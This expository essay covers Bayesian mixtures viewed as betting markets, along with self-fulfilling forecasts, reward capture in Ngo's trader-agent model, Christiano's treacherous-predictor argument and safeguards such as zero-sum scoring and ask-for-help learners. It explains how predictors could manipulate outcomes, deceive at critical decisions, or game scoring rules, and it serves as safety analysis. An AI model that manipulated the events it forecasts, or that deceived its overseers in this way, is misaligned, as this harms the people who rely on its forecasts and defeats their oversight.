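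The comparison also shows how control differs from money. When the cake is red, Alice's weight is 0.9. If the robot can cut the cake anywhere and Alice and Bob have logarithmic utility, she gets 90% of it, as would a Kelly bettor who had her beliefs and started with half the wealth. If both instead have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, her weight is still 0.9, but the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights, so she gets only 75%. The weights follow Bayes' rule whatever the parties' utility functions, but the goods they receive do so only if utility is logarithmic.

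### What the parties still have to settle

The theorem does not specify the starting weights. A policy that gives Alice every cake is also Pareto optimal, and corresponds to a weight of zero for Bob. Critch notes that any workable agreement must also give each party at least what it could get without an agreement.

Equal weights don't guarantee this. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is still 90% sure that it will be green. If they start with equal weights, a green cake lowers Alice's weight to 0.31, which is below 1/3, so Bob gets the whole cake. Alice therefore expects 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 she would get from a simple split, while Bob expects 27.

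They can both do better than a split if Alice starts with a weight of 9/17, or about 0.53. A green cake then lowers her weight to exactly 1/3, which makes the robot indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob. If the robot decides by a fair coin toss, Alice expects 22 and Bob expects 22.5. The theorem allows the coin toss but does not require it. Critch lists the lack of a rule for choosing among tied policies as a gap.

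Alice may also have a reason to lie. If the weights start equal and she claims to think red and green equally likely, a green cake lowers her weight only to 0.36, and the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 26 instead of 18. Critch mentions this kind of problem but leaves it open.

The agreement must also be binding, because once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would much rather have half of it than keep to the policy. Critch and Russell accept that the scheme works only if the parties honor their contract after its implicit bets are settled.

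Finally, the parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should learn from his beliefs before she bets against them. Critch suggests she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

### Would a selfish party accept these bets?

Abram Demski applied Critch's theorem to a group that chooses its own joint policy without a machine. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, he observes that the members' weights change exactly as the wealth of Kelly bettors does, as if each member were betting its control over the group.

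Demski found this puzzling. An earlier post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, had argued that the Kelly rule makes sense mainly for people whose utility is logarithmic in wealth, and the value of control is rarely close to logarithmic in weight. In the original cake example, Alice gets half the cake at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3, and all of it above that. If her weight is 0.6, a bet that will move it to 0.55 or 0.65 makes no difference to her, but one that might take it past 2/3 matters a great deal. A selfish Alice would plan her bets around these thresholds, which Bayes' rule ignores. Demski concluded that the members must be betting for the good of the group, and called the bets altruistic.

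A commenter replied that ordinary self-interest is enough to explain them, as long as the parties judge the bets before the observation. Suppose the value of half a cake can vary. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from letting the colour decide, so both prefer that to a split as long as half a cake is worth less than 27 to them. After a red cake, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice everything scores 27 and a split scores whatever half a cake is worth. The robot therefore switches from betting to splitting when half a cake is worth more than 27, which is also when both parties prefer a split. The thresholds affect which action the robot takes, so they don't need to affect the weights too. Many changes in weight don't affect any action, and those changes are harmless.

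The commenter also argued that influence isn't like money. On this view, the weight Bob keeps after a red cake reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he considered unlikely, and isn't compensation for losing. Demski conceded the point and agreed that no party has a selfish reason to object to a bet that leaves every party better off in its own judgment.

The concession seems right, though it covers only part of the theorem. A Pareto-optimal policy leaves no mutually beneficial bets unmade, but it need not be better for everyone than a particular alternative. The Alice who is 60% sure of red would refuse equal starting weights because she would do better with a plain split. She would accept the policy that starts her weight at 9/17 and tosses a coin. Self-interest explains why the weights move as they do, but the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights.

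The puzzle about logarithms comes from treating weight as something a party owns and spends. In his post, Demski compares weights to exchange rates and notes that nobody spends them to get things done.

Another comment on the post suggests picturing all possible futures as real. A party's beliefs then describe how much it cares about each future, and the bets give it more say in the futures it cares about most.

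### Shares for possible selves

Scott Garrabrant uses a similar picture to explain why one person might follow the Kelly rule. Suppose someone with $100 thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and can bet on either side at even odds. The person has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Betting all $100 on heads maximizes expected money but leaves the tails self with nothing. Garrabrant proposes treating each self as the owner of a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self puts $60 on heads and the tails self puts $40 on tails. The two bets partly cancel out, leaving a net $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

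Garrabrant compares this to proportional representation and illustrates it with three bettors. The first is the person just described. The second also has $100 but thinks the coin has a 90% chance of landing tails, so bets a net $80 on tails. The third, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% probability and bets $60 on it. The first two bettors together also have $200 and a net $60 on tails, so their combined position matches hers.

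If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has $120, the second has $20, and Marge has $140. Heads was six times as likely under the first bettor's belief as under the second's, so Marge now trusts the first bettor six times as much as the second. Her probability for heads rises to 37/70, or about 53%, and she bets $8 on heads. The first bettor puts $24 on heads and the second puts $16 on tails, for the same net bet. As with the pooled bettors earlier, Marge is equivalent to the other two combined, and their bets against each other change their shares of the money just as her Bayesian updates change her trust in each of them.

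This fails if everyone stakes everything on the likelier side. Marge would bet $200 on tails, while the first two bettors' bets would cancel out. The result would depend on who counts as a single bettor, much as majority voting depends on who belongs to which bloc. Garrabrant suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw these boundaries.

Critch's theorem doesn't determine which of these ways of betting to use. At even odds, every dollar the heads self gains costs the tails self a dollar, so any bet from $100 on heads to $100 on tails is Pareto optimal between them. Staking everything on heads maximizes the probability-weighted sum of their winnings. The Kelly bet comes from an additional rule about what each self deserves.

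That rule needs more detail when the odds are unfair. Suppose each winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the heads self bets $60 and the tails self bets $40, the person ends up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. Betting on both sides now wastes money, so the selves should cancel some of their bets and share the savings. Garrabrant has them settle this by Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. It maximizes the product of what the parties gain over having no deal, with each gain raised to the power of that party's bargaining strength. If having no deal means having no money, and each self's strength is its probability, the selves maximize

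0.6 ln(money after heads) + 0.4 ln(money after tails),

which is expected log wealth. They bet about $17.89 on heads, for $117 after heads or $82.11 after tails.

The whole saving goes to the tails self because both selves bargain as though they would get nothing without a deal. If they would instead have made their separate bets, the same bargaining rule leads them to bet about $20.36 and share the saving, which leaves $119.34 after heads or $79.64 after tails. So at unfair odds, the argument yields the Kelly rule only with a particular choice of what the selves get if they don't agree.

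Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet, whereas the usual case for the Kelly rule depends on many repeated bets. But a bettor who follows it gives up expected money for the sake of a self who may never exist. Garrabrant answers that repeatedly maximizing expected money puts all the money in one very unlikely future, as in the earlier example of fifty bets, and none of it can be moved to the other futures. People who value money in proportion to its amount may not see why this should bother them on a single bet.

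### An agent made of traders

Richard Ngo goes further than Critch or Garrabrant and imagines an agent whose beliefs, actions and values all come from traders inside it. The proposal has no supporting theorem like Critch's, and Ngo presents it as a rough toy model assembled mostly from other people's ideas, particularly Garrabrant's and Demski's.

The traders bet on what the agent will sense next, bid in an auction for control of its actions over the next several steps, and vote on which actions deserve reward and which states of the world have value. They earn money from accurate predictions and from actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids, votes, and the computation needed to decide what to trade. New traders keep entering, and simpler ones tend to enter earlier, as in logical induction. Traders that perform similar computations can save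 money by merging.

In this model, traders who predict or act well have the most money to spend on votes, so they largely determine the agent's values. Ngo expects them to vote for values expressed in the concepts they already use for prediction and action, since using a second set of concepts would take extra resources. For example, an agent whose richest traders predict and act using concepts about people's feelings would tend to acquire values about feelings.

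In Critch's theorem, the parties keep the same goals throughout and gain weight only by predicting observations, so a party gains nothing directly from having goals that are easy to achieve. In Ngo's model, a trader can also earn money by acting successfully, and then spend it on changing what counts as success. A trader that controls actions may also profit by making events match its own predictions.

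Other researchers have worked on the auction part of this picture. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) discuss "market-based agents", learning systems that choose actions through an internal market of sub-agents. They propose dividing the state of the world into several "goods", so that the sub-agents can specialize more and work in parallel. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a working system in which AI agents use bids and rewards to learn when their contributions help. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market design, such as the auction. This is some evidence for letting traders bid for actions, but not for letting them vote on the reward as well, which wasn't tested.

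### Could a rich trader capture the reward?

A commenter thought Ngo's agent would by default end up rewarding itself for nothing. A rich trader could vote to reward something it found easy, collect the reward, and use the money to keep the rule in place.

Ngo disagreed that this would happen by default. If the reward is easy to get, other traders can get it too, so they will bid more for control of the agent's actions. If control brings a $10 reward, competing bids should rise to nearly $10, leaving the winner almost no profit. To keep making money, the rich trader would have to reward something that only it could do. Ngo also suggested that votes should become more expensive as a trader buys more of them. Under quadratic voting, for instance, the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, so a trader that spends 100 times as much as another gets only 10 times as many votes.

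Other traders could also keep earning money from their predictions. The rich trader might try to stop this by keeping the agent somewhere with little left to predict, such as a dark room. Most of the others would vote against rewarding that, so Ngo thought it could work only if the trader already held a large part of the wealth.

The commenter was not persuaded. A trader with most of the money can stay in control forever just by matching its rivals at an easy task and reinvesting. Competition for control removes its profits, but it keeps its position if it breaks even. The commenter saw no real solution except making the agent explore at random or occasionally giving money to other traders, which resembles the transfers that keep weights from vanishing in a mixture.

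Ngo does not claim that the model rules out capture, and thinks it shouldn't, since people do join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. An agent can also come to believe that trying anything new would bring terrible punishment, and so never find out otherwise. Ngo therefore treats capture as something to make unlikely by adjusting the model's settings, perhaps by subsidizing some traders. Ngo suggests that people's built-in desire for social status works like a trader that receives money regardless of how well it predicts.

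A related theory avoids this kind of capture by not letting hypotheses vote on the reward. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent, in this theory, tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that keep their promises of high rewards. A hypothesis that promises too much loses influence, but the agent will always test it again. The decision problem supplies the rewards, so the theory doesn't explain how an agent might acquire its values, which the voting in Ngo's model is meant to explain.

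## Predictors that influence the events they are scored on

Nearly every result so far has relied on outcomes being independent of the forecasts, as rainfall is. But predictors can influence many outcomes. A published warning that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money, and a goalkeeper may bet on a match he is playing in. In such cases, a predictor can gain weight either by forecasting better than the others or by influencing the outcomes.

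### Gaining weight by surprising the others

Each round adds ln(p/q) to a Kelly bettor's log wealth, where p is the probability the bettor gave to the outcome that occurred and q is that outcome's price. If every predictor in a mixture gives a routine event a probability of 0.95, the price is also 0.95, so no predictor's weight changes when the event happens, even though each has a log loss of only 0.05 nats.

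Suppose one predictor can secretly arrange the outcome of an event that the others regard as a coin toss. It forecasts 0.99 against a price near 0.5 and gains ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.68 nats, when the arrangement works. The arrangement fails 1% of the time, so the average gain is 0.64 nats a round. If the predictor starts with a thousandth of the weight, it has half after about 11 rounds.

A predictor gains much less by making the world more predictable. If the same predictor raised the chance of the routine event from 0.95 to 0.999 and every predictor adjusted its forecast to match, all the forecasts would improve equally and the weights would not change. Even if no other predictor adjusted, it would gain only 0.046 nats a round.

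Abram Demski drew attention to this kind of selection and compared it to evolution. A gene that makes its carriers give off a toxic gas would spread if the gas harmed them slightly less than it harmed everyone else, even though every animal would be worse off. Similarly, a predictor gains weight if it raises its own log loss by 0.3 nats and everyone else's by 0.4.

Demski's example is a mixture that produces diagnostic logs along with its forecasts. People read the logs, and each predictor can write to them. A predictor might print stock tips, for instance, and people would focus most on the predictors with the most weight. A message that made people easier to predict would help many predictors, while one that led people to do something only its author had predicted would help only that author. Demski concluded that such a mixture would come to be dominated by predictors that make events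 as hard as possible for the rest of the mixture to predict, while still predicting those events themselves.

How much harm this does depends on how many predictors do it. A lone manipulator soon has most of the weight, and the mixture's forecasts then become nearly as good as its own. If it started with a thousandth of the weight, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the manipulator's by at most 6.9 nats. Rival manipulators do lasting damage. Suppose two with equal weight take turns arranging the result, and each treats the other's rounds as coin tosses. Each has an expected loss of 0.06 nats in its own rounds and 0.69 in its rival's, so neither gains a permanent lead. The mixture loses about 0.37 nats a round indefinitely, compared with 0.20 for correct forecasts of the routine event.

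The regret bound holds even when predictors influence the outcomes. But it only compares the mixture with its members on the outcomes that occurred, so it doesn't protect against predictors that make those outcomes worse.

A betting market on how long a public figure will live rewards anyone who bets on an early death and then causes it. Demski regards this well-known problem as the same failure, since the death is hard to predict but easier to cause.

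A predictor may be able to influence which questions come up without any special channel, because some learning systems choose which data to collect next according to where their forecasts are most uncertain. In a discussion of Demski's argument, one commenter doubted that this influence is always a fault. A predictor that does well on the new questions must have information that the others lack, and it should get more weight if that information is genuine. The problem arises when the predictor has brought about the facts it predicts, like someone who writes a story and then wins quizzes about it.

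### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also influence events through the forecast itself. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine built to forecast as accurately as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists two of the problems the story's characters raise. The first is that people act on the machine's answers, so stocks rise if it predicts that they will. The second is that the machine may push the world toward whatever is easiest to predict.

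The characters disagree about what the machine will do. An intern thinks that several forecasts might each come true if announced, and that the machine will have to choose among them. An engineer suspects that it might end up maximizing prediction error. A mathematician replies that a system that only adjusts its output toward past outcomes might not find a self-fulfilling forecast, and could cycle instead. Demski has said that he doesn't endorse any one character's view, and that he meant the ending partly to show that none of them had got it right.

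An ordinary Bayesian mixture can behave in either of the last two ways the story describes for self-fulfilling forecasts, settling on one or circling, depending on how people react to the price. Take two predictors with equal weight and fixed forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose first that the event always happens with exactly the probability the price gives it. A predictor's expected weight after the next round is then

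wᵢ · Σ q(y) · pᵢ(y)/q(y) = wᵢ,

so on average nobody gains. Luck still moves the weights, and they eventually settle on one predictor. The chance that a given predictor wins equals its starting weight. Half the time the price therefore ends up near 0.3 and half the time near 0.7, and either way the winner's record looks excellent.

Suppose instead that people react against the forecast, as they might avoid a fashion that everyone expects to be popular, so the event happens with probability 1 − q. When the 0.7 predictor has nearly all the weight, the true chance is close to 0.3, and the other predictor gains on it by about 0.34 nats a round. Neither predictor's weight vanishes, and the price keeps fluctuating around 0.5.

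A forecast is performative if making it changes the probability of the event it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider an expert who takes this effect into account and announces whatever forecast gives the best expected score. Let f(p) be the event's true probability once the expert has announced p. An honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

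Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the true chance of the event f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because it is the only one that equals the chance it produces. An expert paid by the Brier score does better by announcing 0.8, which makes the true chance 0.68 and gives an expected squared error of 0.232, compared with 0.240 for the honest forecast. The exaggerated forecast is 0.12 above the true chance, but it moves that chance further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

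Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on f, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They also show that, for the Brier score and two outcomes, the error is at most the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the example, this bound is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the actual error.

With several honest forecasts to choose from, the score can also favor a bad one. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond so that

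f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest. Under log loss, 10% and 90% score equally well, with an expected loss of 0.325 nats. But announcing about 97% scores best, because it makes the chance of a run about 94% and lowers the expected loss to 0.252 nats. An AI that maximized this score would therefore bring on a run at a bank that would very probably have survived if it had announced 10%.

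A better scoring rule helps only a little. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the error as small as one likes if the slope of f has a known limit. But the stakes must then vary enormously with the forecast, so a small error might cost millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

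Markets can do better when every trader is small. No trader can then move the price much, so each treats the event's chance as given and trades against any price that looks wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the price then ends up close to an honest forecast. Learning methods that keep adjusting toward observed outcomes, without considering how their forecasts affect those outcomes, can also reach an honest forecast, though which one depends on where they start. However, Bayes' rule tends to concentrate weight on one predictor, so a mixture may not keep the many small traders that the market result requires.

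A more radical remedy is to ask only about situations that the forecast cannot influence. If an automatic system compares each forecast with the outcome and no person sees the forecast beforehand, the forecast cannot make itself come true. But people usually ask for forecasts to act on them.

### Scoring predictors against one another

A decision maker can ask a forecaster to predict what would happen under each available action, choose one, and score only the forecasts about that action. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome, but this method gives the forecaster a reason to influence which action is chosen.

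In an example from Othman and Sandholm, action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. An honest expert leads the decision maker to choose A, and has an expected log loss of 0.69 nats. If the expert falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses B, and the expert's honest forecast of 25% for B has an expected loss of 0.56 nats. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single expert avoids this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

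*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses at least two experts to remove the incentive to steer a decision maker toward actions whose outcomes are easy to predict. Each expert's score is their ordinary score minus the average of the others' ordinary scores, so the scores sum to zero. Steering toward such an action raises every expert's ordinary score equally, so no expert gains from it.

If two experts both tell the lie about A, the decision maker chooses B, both forecast B correctly, and both score zero. Either expert could do better by honestly reporting 50% for A. If the decision maker believes the more favorable forecast for each action, that report gets A chosen, and the expert who made it beats the other by an expected 0.22 nats, so the joint lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision maker takes the best action and all the experts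 forecast it honestly. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all actions, all outcomes and all experts alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. The training deliberately rewarded each network for influencing which action was chosen. With ordinary scores, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the benefit to the user stopped growing early. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned, and when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did this faster than ending the reward for influence did.

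Zero-sum scoring closely resembles a betting market, where each bettor also gains only by beating the others. Demski found that relative scores encourage manipulation, while Hudson found that they remove the incentive for it. The results differ because Hudson's proof assumes that all the experts have the same information, so any event one of them brings about is equally predictable to the rest. Demski's manipulator gains because it alone knows what it has arranged.

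Hudson's scheme can also fail when one expert has private knowledge. Suppose two experts know that A has a 60% chance of success. One of them, the insider, also knows that B has a 1% chance, while the other believes it has 50%. The decision maker takes the action with the higher average forecast, a rule that works for two equally informed experts. If both are honest, the decision maker chooses A and the experts tie. But if the insider reports 1% for A and 20% for B, the averages are 30.5% and 35%, so the decision maker chooses B. The insider then beats the other expert by an expected 0.46 nats, and the decision maker's chance of success falls from 60% to 1%. Hudson identifies the assumption of equal information as the main theoretical gap. The experiments varied the experts' information only mildly, by switching off random parts of the same network.

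### A predictor that waits

The manipulators so far have gained weight by influencing events. Another kind of predictor gains weight by forecasting accurately, then gives it up by making a deliberate error when that would serve some aim of its own. The best-known version of this worry, due to Paul Christiano, concerns the Solomonoff prior, a mixture over all computer programs. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2^(−n), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. To forecast the next bit after 0101, the mixture compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

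Mark Xu set out Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The prior penalizes programs for their length but not their running time, and a very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws. Over enough time, some of these universes may produce intelligent beings with goals. Such beings could work out that someone elsewhere is using the Solomonoff prior to make decisions, and that a certain part of their own universe serves as the program's output. By controlling that part, they could forecast our observations accurately to maintain their program's weight, then give a false forecast when an important decision depended on it.

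Xu estimates that about 16 bytes might be enough to specify such a universe using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu thinks the beings could also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. If they care about only one universe in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, they can put correspondingly more weight on their forecasts there.

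Those two factors multiply to between a billion and a trillion, which is worth 30 to 40 bits, or at most about five bytes. That does not cover even the smallest universe in Xu's range. The rest of the advantage would have to come from the length of the honest program, which must describe our universe and specify where in it to find the observer's data. The simulated beings could work out that location for themselves. The argument depends on how many bits this would save them, which nobody knows.

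Xu argues that when a program forecasts well and later misleads, the plan to mislead adds nothing to the program's length. The program contains only the laws of the simulated universe, and the plan comes from the beings who evolve there. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must contain the plan and so must be longer than one that only forecasts well.

Others have doubted that the beings would simulate other universes, since this would take vast amounts of computation and groups with opposing goals might cancel each other out. Xu answers that the computation is worthwhile if it brings influence over many universes, and that a hundred groups could each act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with each other. A prior that also penalizes long running times would make the simulations less likely, though Xu does not think it rules them out.

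A more serious objection comes from the regret bound. If some program correctly describes the world, the mixture's total extra log loss relative to that program is finite. With enough data, the simulated beings can therefore keep their weight only by forecasting as well as that program does, which prevents them from manipulating anything. Defenders of the argument reply that the beings can save their errors for decisions on which feedback comes too late or never.

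No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so it is also unclear how much an argument about it matters in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two standard defenses of the prior are in tension. One is that versions based on different programming languages agree after enough data, and the other is that computers can approximate the prior. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the worry more seriously than before because the ideal mixture has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world. This may leave it open to exploitation, though Wyeth still has many reservations. A commenter replied that any real machine would use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. In an earlier discussion, one defender of the argument also thought it unlikely to be very important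 in realistic cases, because a system that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly.

### Counting the errors

The danger exists even without simulated universes, because any mixture may contain a predictor that forecasts well for a while and then stops. The ln(1/w) bound limits how often such predictors can mislead the mixture.

Suppose one predictor gives every actual outcome a probability of 1 and starts with a weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Whenever the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 1% or less, Bayes' rule multiplies this predictor's weight by at least 100. Three such errors multiply it by at least a million, which brings it to at least 0.95. A fourth would take it above 1, which is impossible. The mixture can therefore make at most three such errors, however long it runs.

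| Starting weight of the correct predictor | Times the truth can get 10% or less | 1% or less | 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−20) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2^(−100) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 2^(−8000), a program of 1,000 bytes | 2,408 | 1,204 | 802 |

These limits apply to the mixture as a whole. A thousand treacherous predictors can't cause three errors each, because every error by the mixture raises the weight of the correct predictor and lowers the combined weight of the others.

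However, a long record of good forecasts gives no protection. As long as the correct predictor and a treacherous one both give the truth a probability of 1, the ratio of their weights does not change. If the treacherous predictor starts half a million times heavier, it is still half a million times heavier after a billion such rounds, and it can still make all of its permitted errors. Longer testing uses up those errors only if the treacherous predictor makes them during the tests.

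The bound also relies on the plain Bayesian update. Fixed share transfers a little weight between predictors after every round to help the mixture adapt to a changing source, but these transfers also let a predictor rebuild its weight after an error just by forecasting as well as the correct one. With two predictors and the earlier transfer rate of 0.0001, the gap between their weights then halves about every 3,500 rounds. A treacherous predictor could therefore mislead the mixture repeatedly by forecasting well for a long stretch before each error.

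Even three errors may be too many, because the bound measures harm in log loss, which treats a wrong forecast about rain the same as a wrong forecast about whether a dam will hold. A predictor that can tell which decisions are irreversible may need only one error to cause lasting harm.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Some errors never count toward the limit. Suppose a mixture forecasts the results of two medical treatments, and a treacherous predictor with nearly all the weight gives the second a 1% chance of working when it would always work. The doctors therefore keep using the first treatment, which all the predictors forecast correctly. Nobody tests the false forecast, so the predictor loses no weight and can determine the doctors' choice forever without using up any of the three errors.

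The doctors could occasionally choose at random. If they gave the second treatment to 1% of patients, they could check the false forecast against those patients' outcomes. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get honest forecasts about every action by giving each some chance of being chosen. However, this includes disastrous actions, which few people would agree to take even occasionally.

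Hudson shows that with zero-sum scores, the decision maker can limit the random choice to actions that would seem acceptable if the true probabilities were known. Another of Hudson's rules picks an action the experts disagree on, if there is one. An expert who lies about an action then causes the decision maker to take it, which exposes the lie. But if honest experts differ even slightly by accident, this rule chooses an action without regard to how good it is. Both results assume that the experts have the same information.

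A learner can instead ask for help when its predictors disagree. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, using a mixture of predictors that forecast the demonstrator's actions. The learner's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any of the leading predictors assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the learner hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

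Suppose two leading predictors give "go" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and "wait" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading predictor gives it, so it goes with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.1. If a third leading predictor is treacherous and puts all its probability on a harmful action to which the other two give zero probability, every minimum falls to zero and the learner always asks. The demonstrator's answer then counts as an observation, and the treacherous predictor loses all its weight because it gave that answer zero probability.

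As long as the correct predictor is among the leaders, the learner never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A treacherous predictor can therefore make the learner ask for help more often, but cannot make it act. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the learner, and that the learner asks for help less often over time.

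This protection works only if the correct predictor is on the list and the threshold for counting as a leader is low enough to include it. If the correct predictor might have only a millionth of the weight, the learner has to consult every predictor with at least that much, so it asks for help more often at first. A demonstrator must also be available to answer in time, and the learner does no better than the person it imitates. But this protection directly addresses the weakness in the counting argument, because it can catch a treacherous predictor before the first harmful error.

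### Whether reweighting can produce manipulation

Some readers of Demski's argument objected that it assumes hypotheses have abilities they lack. In probability theory, a hypothesis is a fixed set of probabilities. It cannot print messages, plan ahead or want more weight. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a predictor with no strategy for influencing events will not acquire one by being reweighted.

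Demski accepted that "want" was shorthand. In a working system, a hypothesis may be software that does more than output probabilities. If some of its other actions happen to raise its weight, software that takes those actions will tend to end up in control, whether or not it has a goal. For example, a program might write random numbers to a log for no reason. If the mixture also has to forecast the log's contents, and only this program can predict them, the program gains weight just as a deliberate manipulator would. Hudson likewise lists selection among competing systems as one way forecasts could come to influence outcomes without anyone designing them to.

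The reply is right about selection, but the objection narrows the cases it applies to. Reweighting can favor manipulators only if the mixture includes them and they can affect events while the weights are changing. A mixture of three rainfall models meets neither condition. A mixture over all programs contains every manipulator that a computer could run, but most of them start with so little weight that they would need a great deal of luck or many successful interventions to matter. If the mixture learns only from historical records, no manipulator can gain weight through influence, because predictors cannot change the past. However, a predictor that waits to manipulate events until someone uses the mixture can keep its weight by forecasting the old records accurately.

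## Whether training a neural network follows the same dynamics

Training a neural network changes its parameters, often billions of them, a little at a time to improve the output. The network has no list of predictors with a weight for each, so applying the market results to it relies on an analogy in which strategies inside the network gain and lose influence during training much as predictors gain and lose weight. The analogy usually uses natural selection as an intermediate step, because natural selection and Bayes' rule share an equation.

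### Bayes' rule as natural selection

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe natural selection in a large population without mutation. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and each of its members leaves fᵢ descendants on average, the share in the next generation is

new xᵢ = xᵢ · fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the average number of descendants over the whole population. A type grows when its fitness is above average. Reading shares as weights, and fitness as the probability pᵢ(y) that predictor i gave to the outcome, turns this into Bayes' rule, with the mixture's probability p(y) as the average fitness. Harper and Shalizi recognised this independently in 2009, according to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026).

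In an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. The environment fluctuates because different outcomes favour different predictors, and there is no variation because updating never creates a new predictor. In the long run, selection favours the predictors closest to the truth in relative entropy and reduces diversity. Losing diversity can be a real disadvantage when every predictor is wrong, as with the earlier forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8.

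Selection need not settle on any predictor if the list of predictors is unlimited. Shalizi gives the example of a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, which forecast the next digit from a fixed number of preceding digits and never rule any digit out. None of them is exactly right, but chains with longer memories can come closer. Weight therefore keeps moving to chains with longer memories, and the total weight on any group of chains with limited memory tends to zero. The mixture's forecasts still converge to the truth, although they always give some probability to the sequence 010, which cannot occur.

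Bayesian updating obeys the replicator equation, but many systems obey it without inferring anything. If several bank accounts earn different rates of interest, for instance, their shares of the total follow the equation exactly. In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the equation, because a type's fitness in biology can depend on the makeup of the whole population, while the probability a hypothesis gives to an outcome doesn't depend on the other hypotheses' weights. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also notes this difference.

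Mutation takes the equation further from Bayes' rule. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* cites a proof that selection with mutation corresponds to a step in a hidden Markov model, where the true state can change between observations, and not to a Bayesian update. The fixed-share rule, which moves a little weight between predictors after every round, has the same structure.

Blume and Easley doubted that economists could simply carry biological models over to markets, where prices respond as capital moves. The same caution applies to neural networks. Whether strategies in a network follow the replicator equation depends on how a training step changes them.

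### Gradient descent on a mixture

The easiest case to check is a network whose output really is a mixture of fixed predictors. Networks usually store such weights as scores zᵢ, which can be any numbers, and convert them into weights with a function called softmax:

wᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Gradient descent on log loss changes each score in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on ln p, the logarithm of the mixture's probability for the observed outcome. Raising zᵢ slightly raises wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers each other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on p and dividing by p gives

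change in zᵢ = η · wᵢ(pᵢ/p − 1),

where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of every step. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of a predictor's weight changes by ln(pᵢ/p), which is close to pᵢ/p − 1 when the predictor roughly agrees with the mixture. The main difference is the extra factor wᵢ, which makes a rare predictor's score move very slowly.

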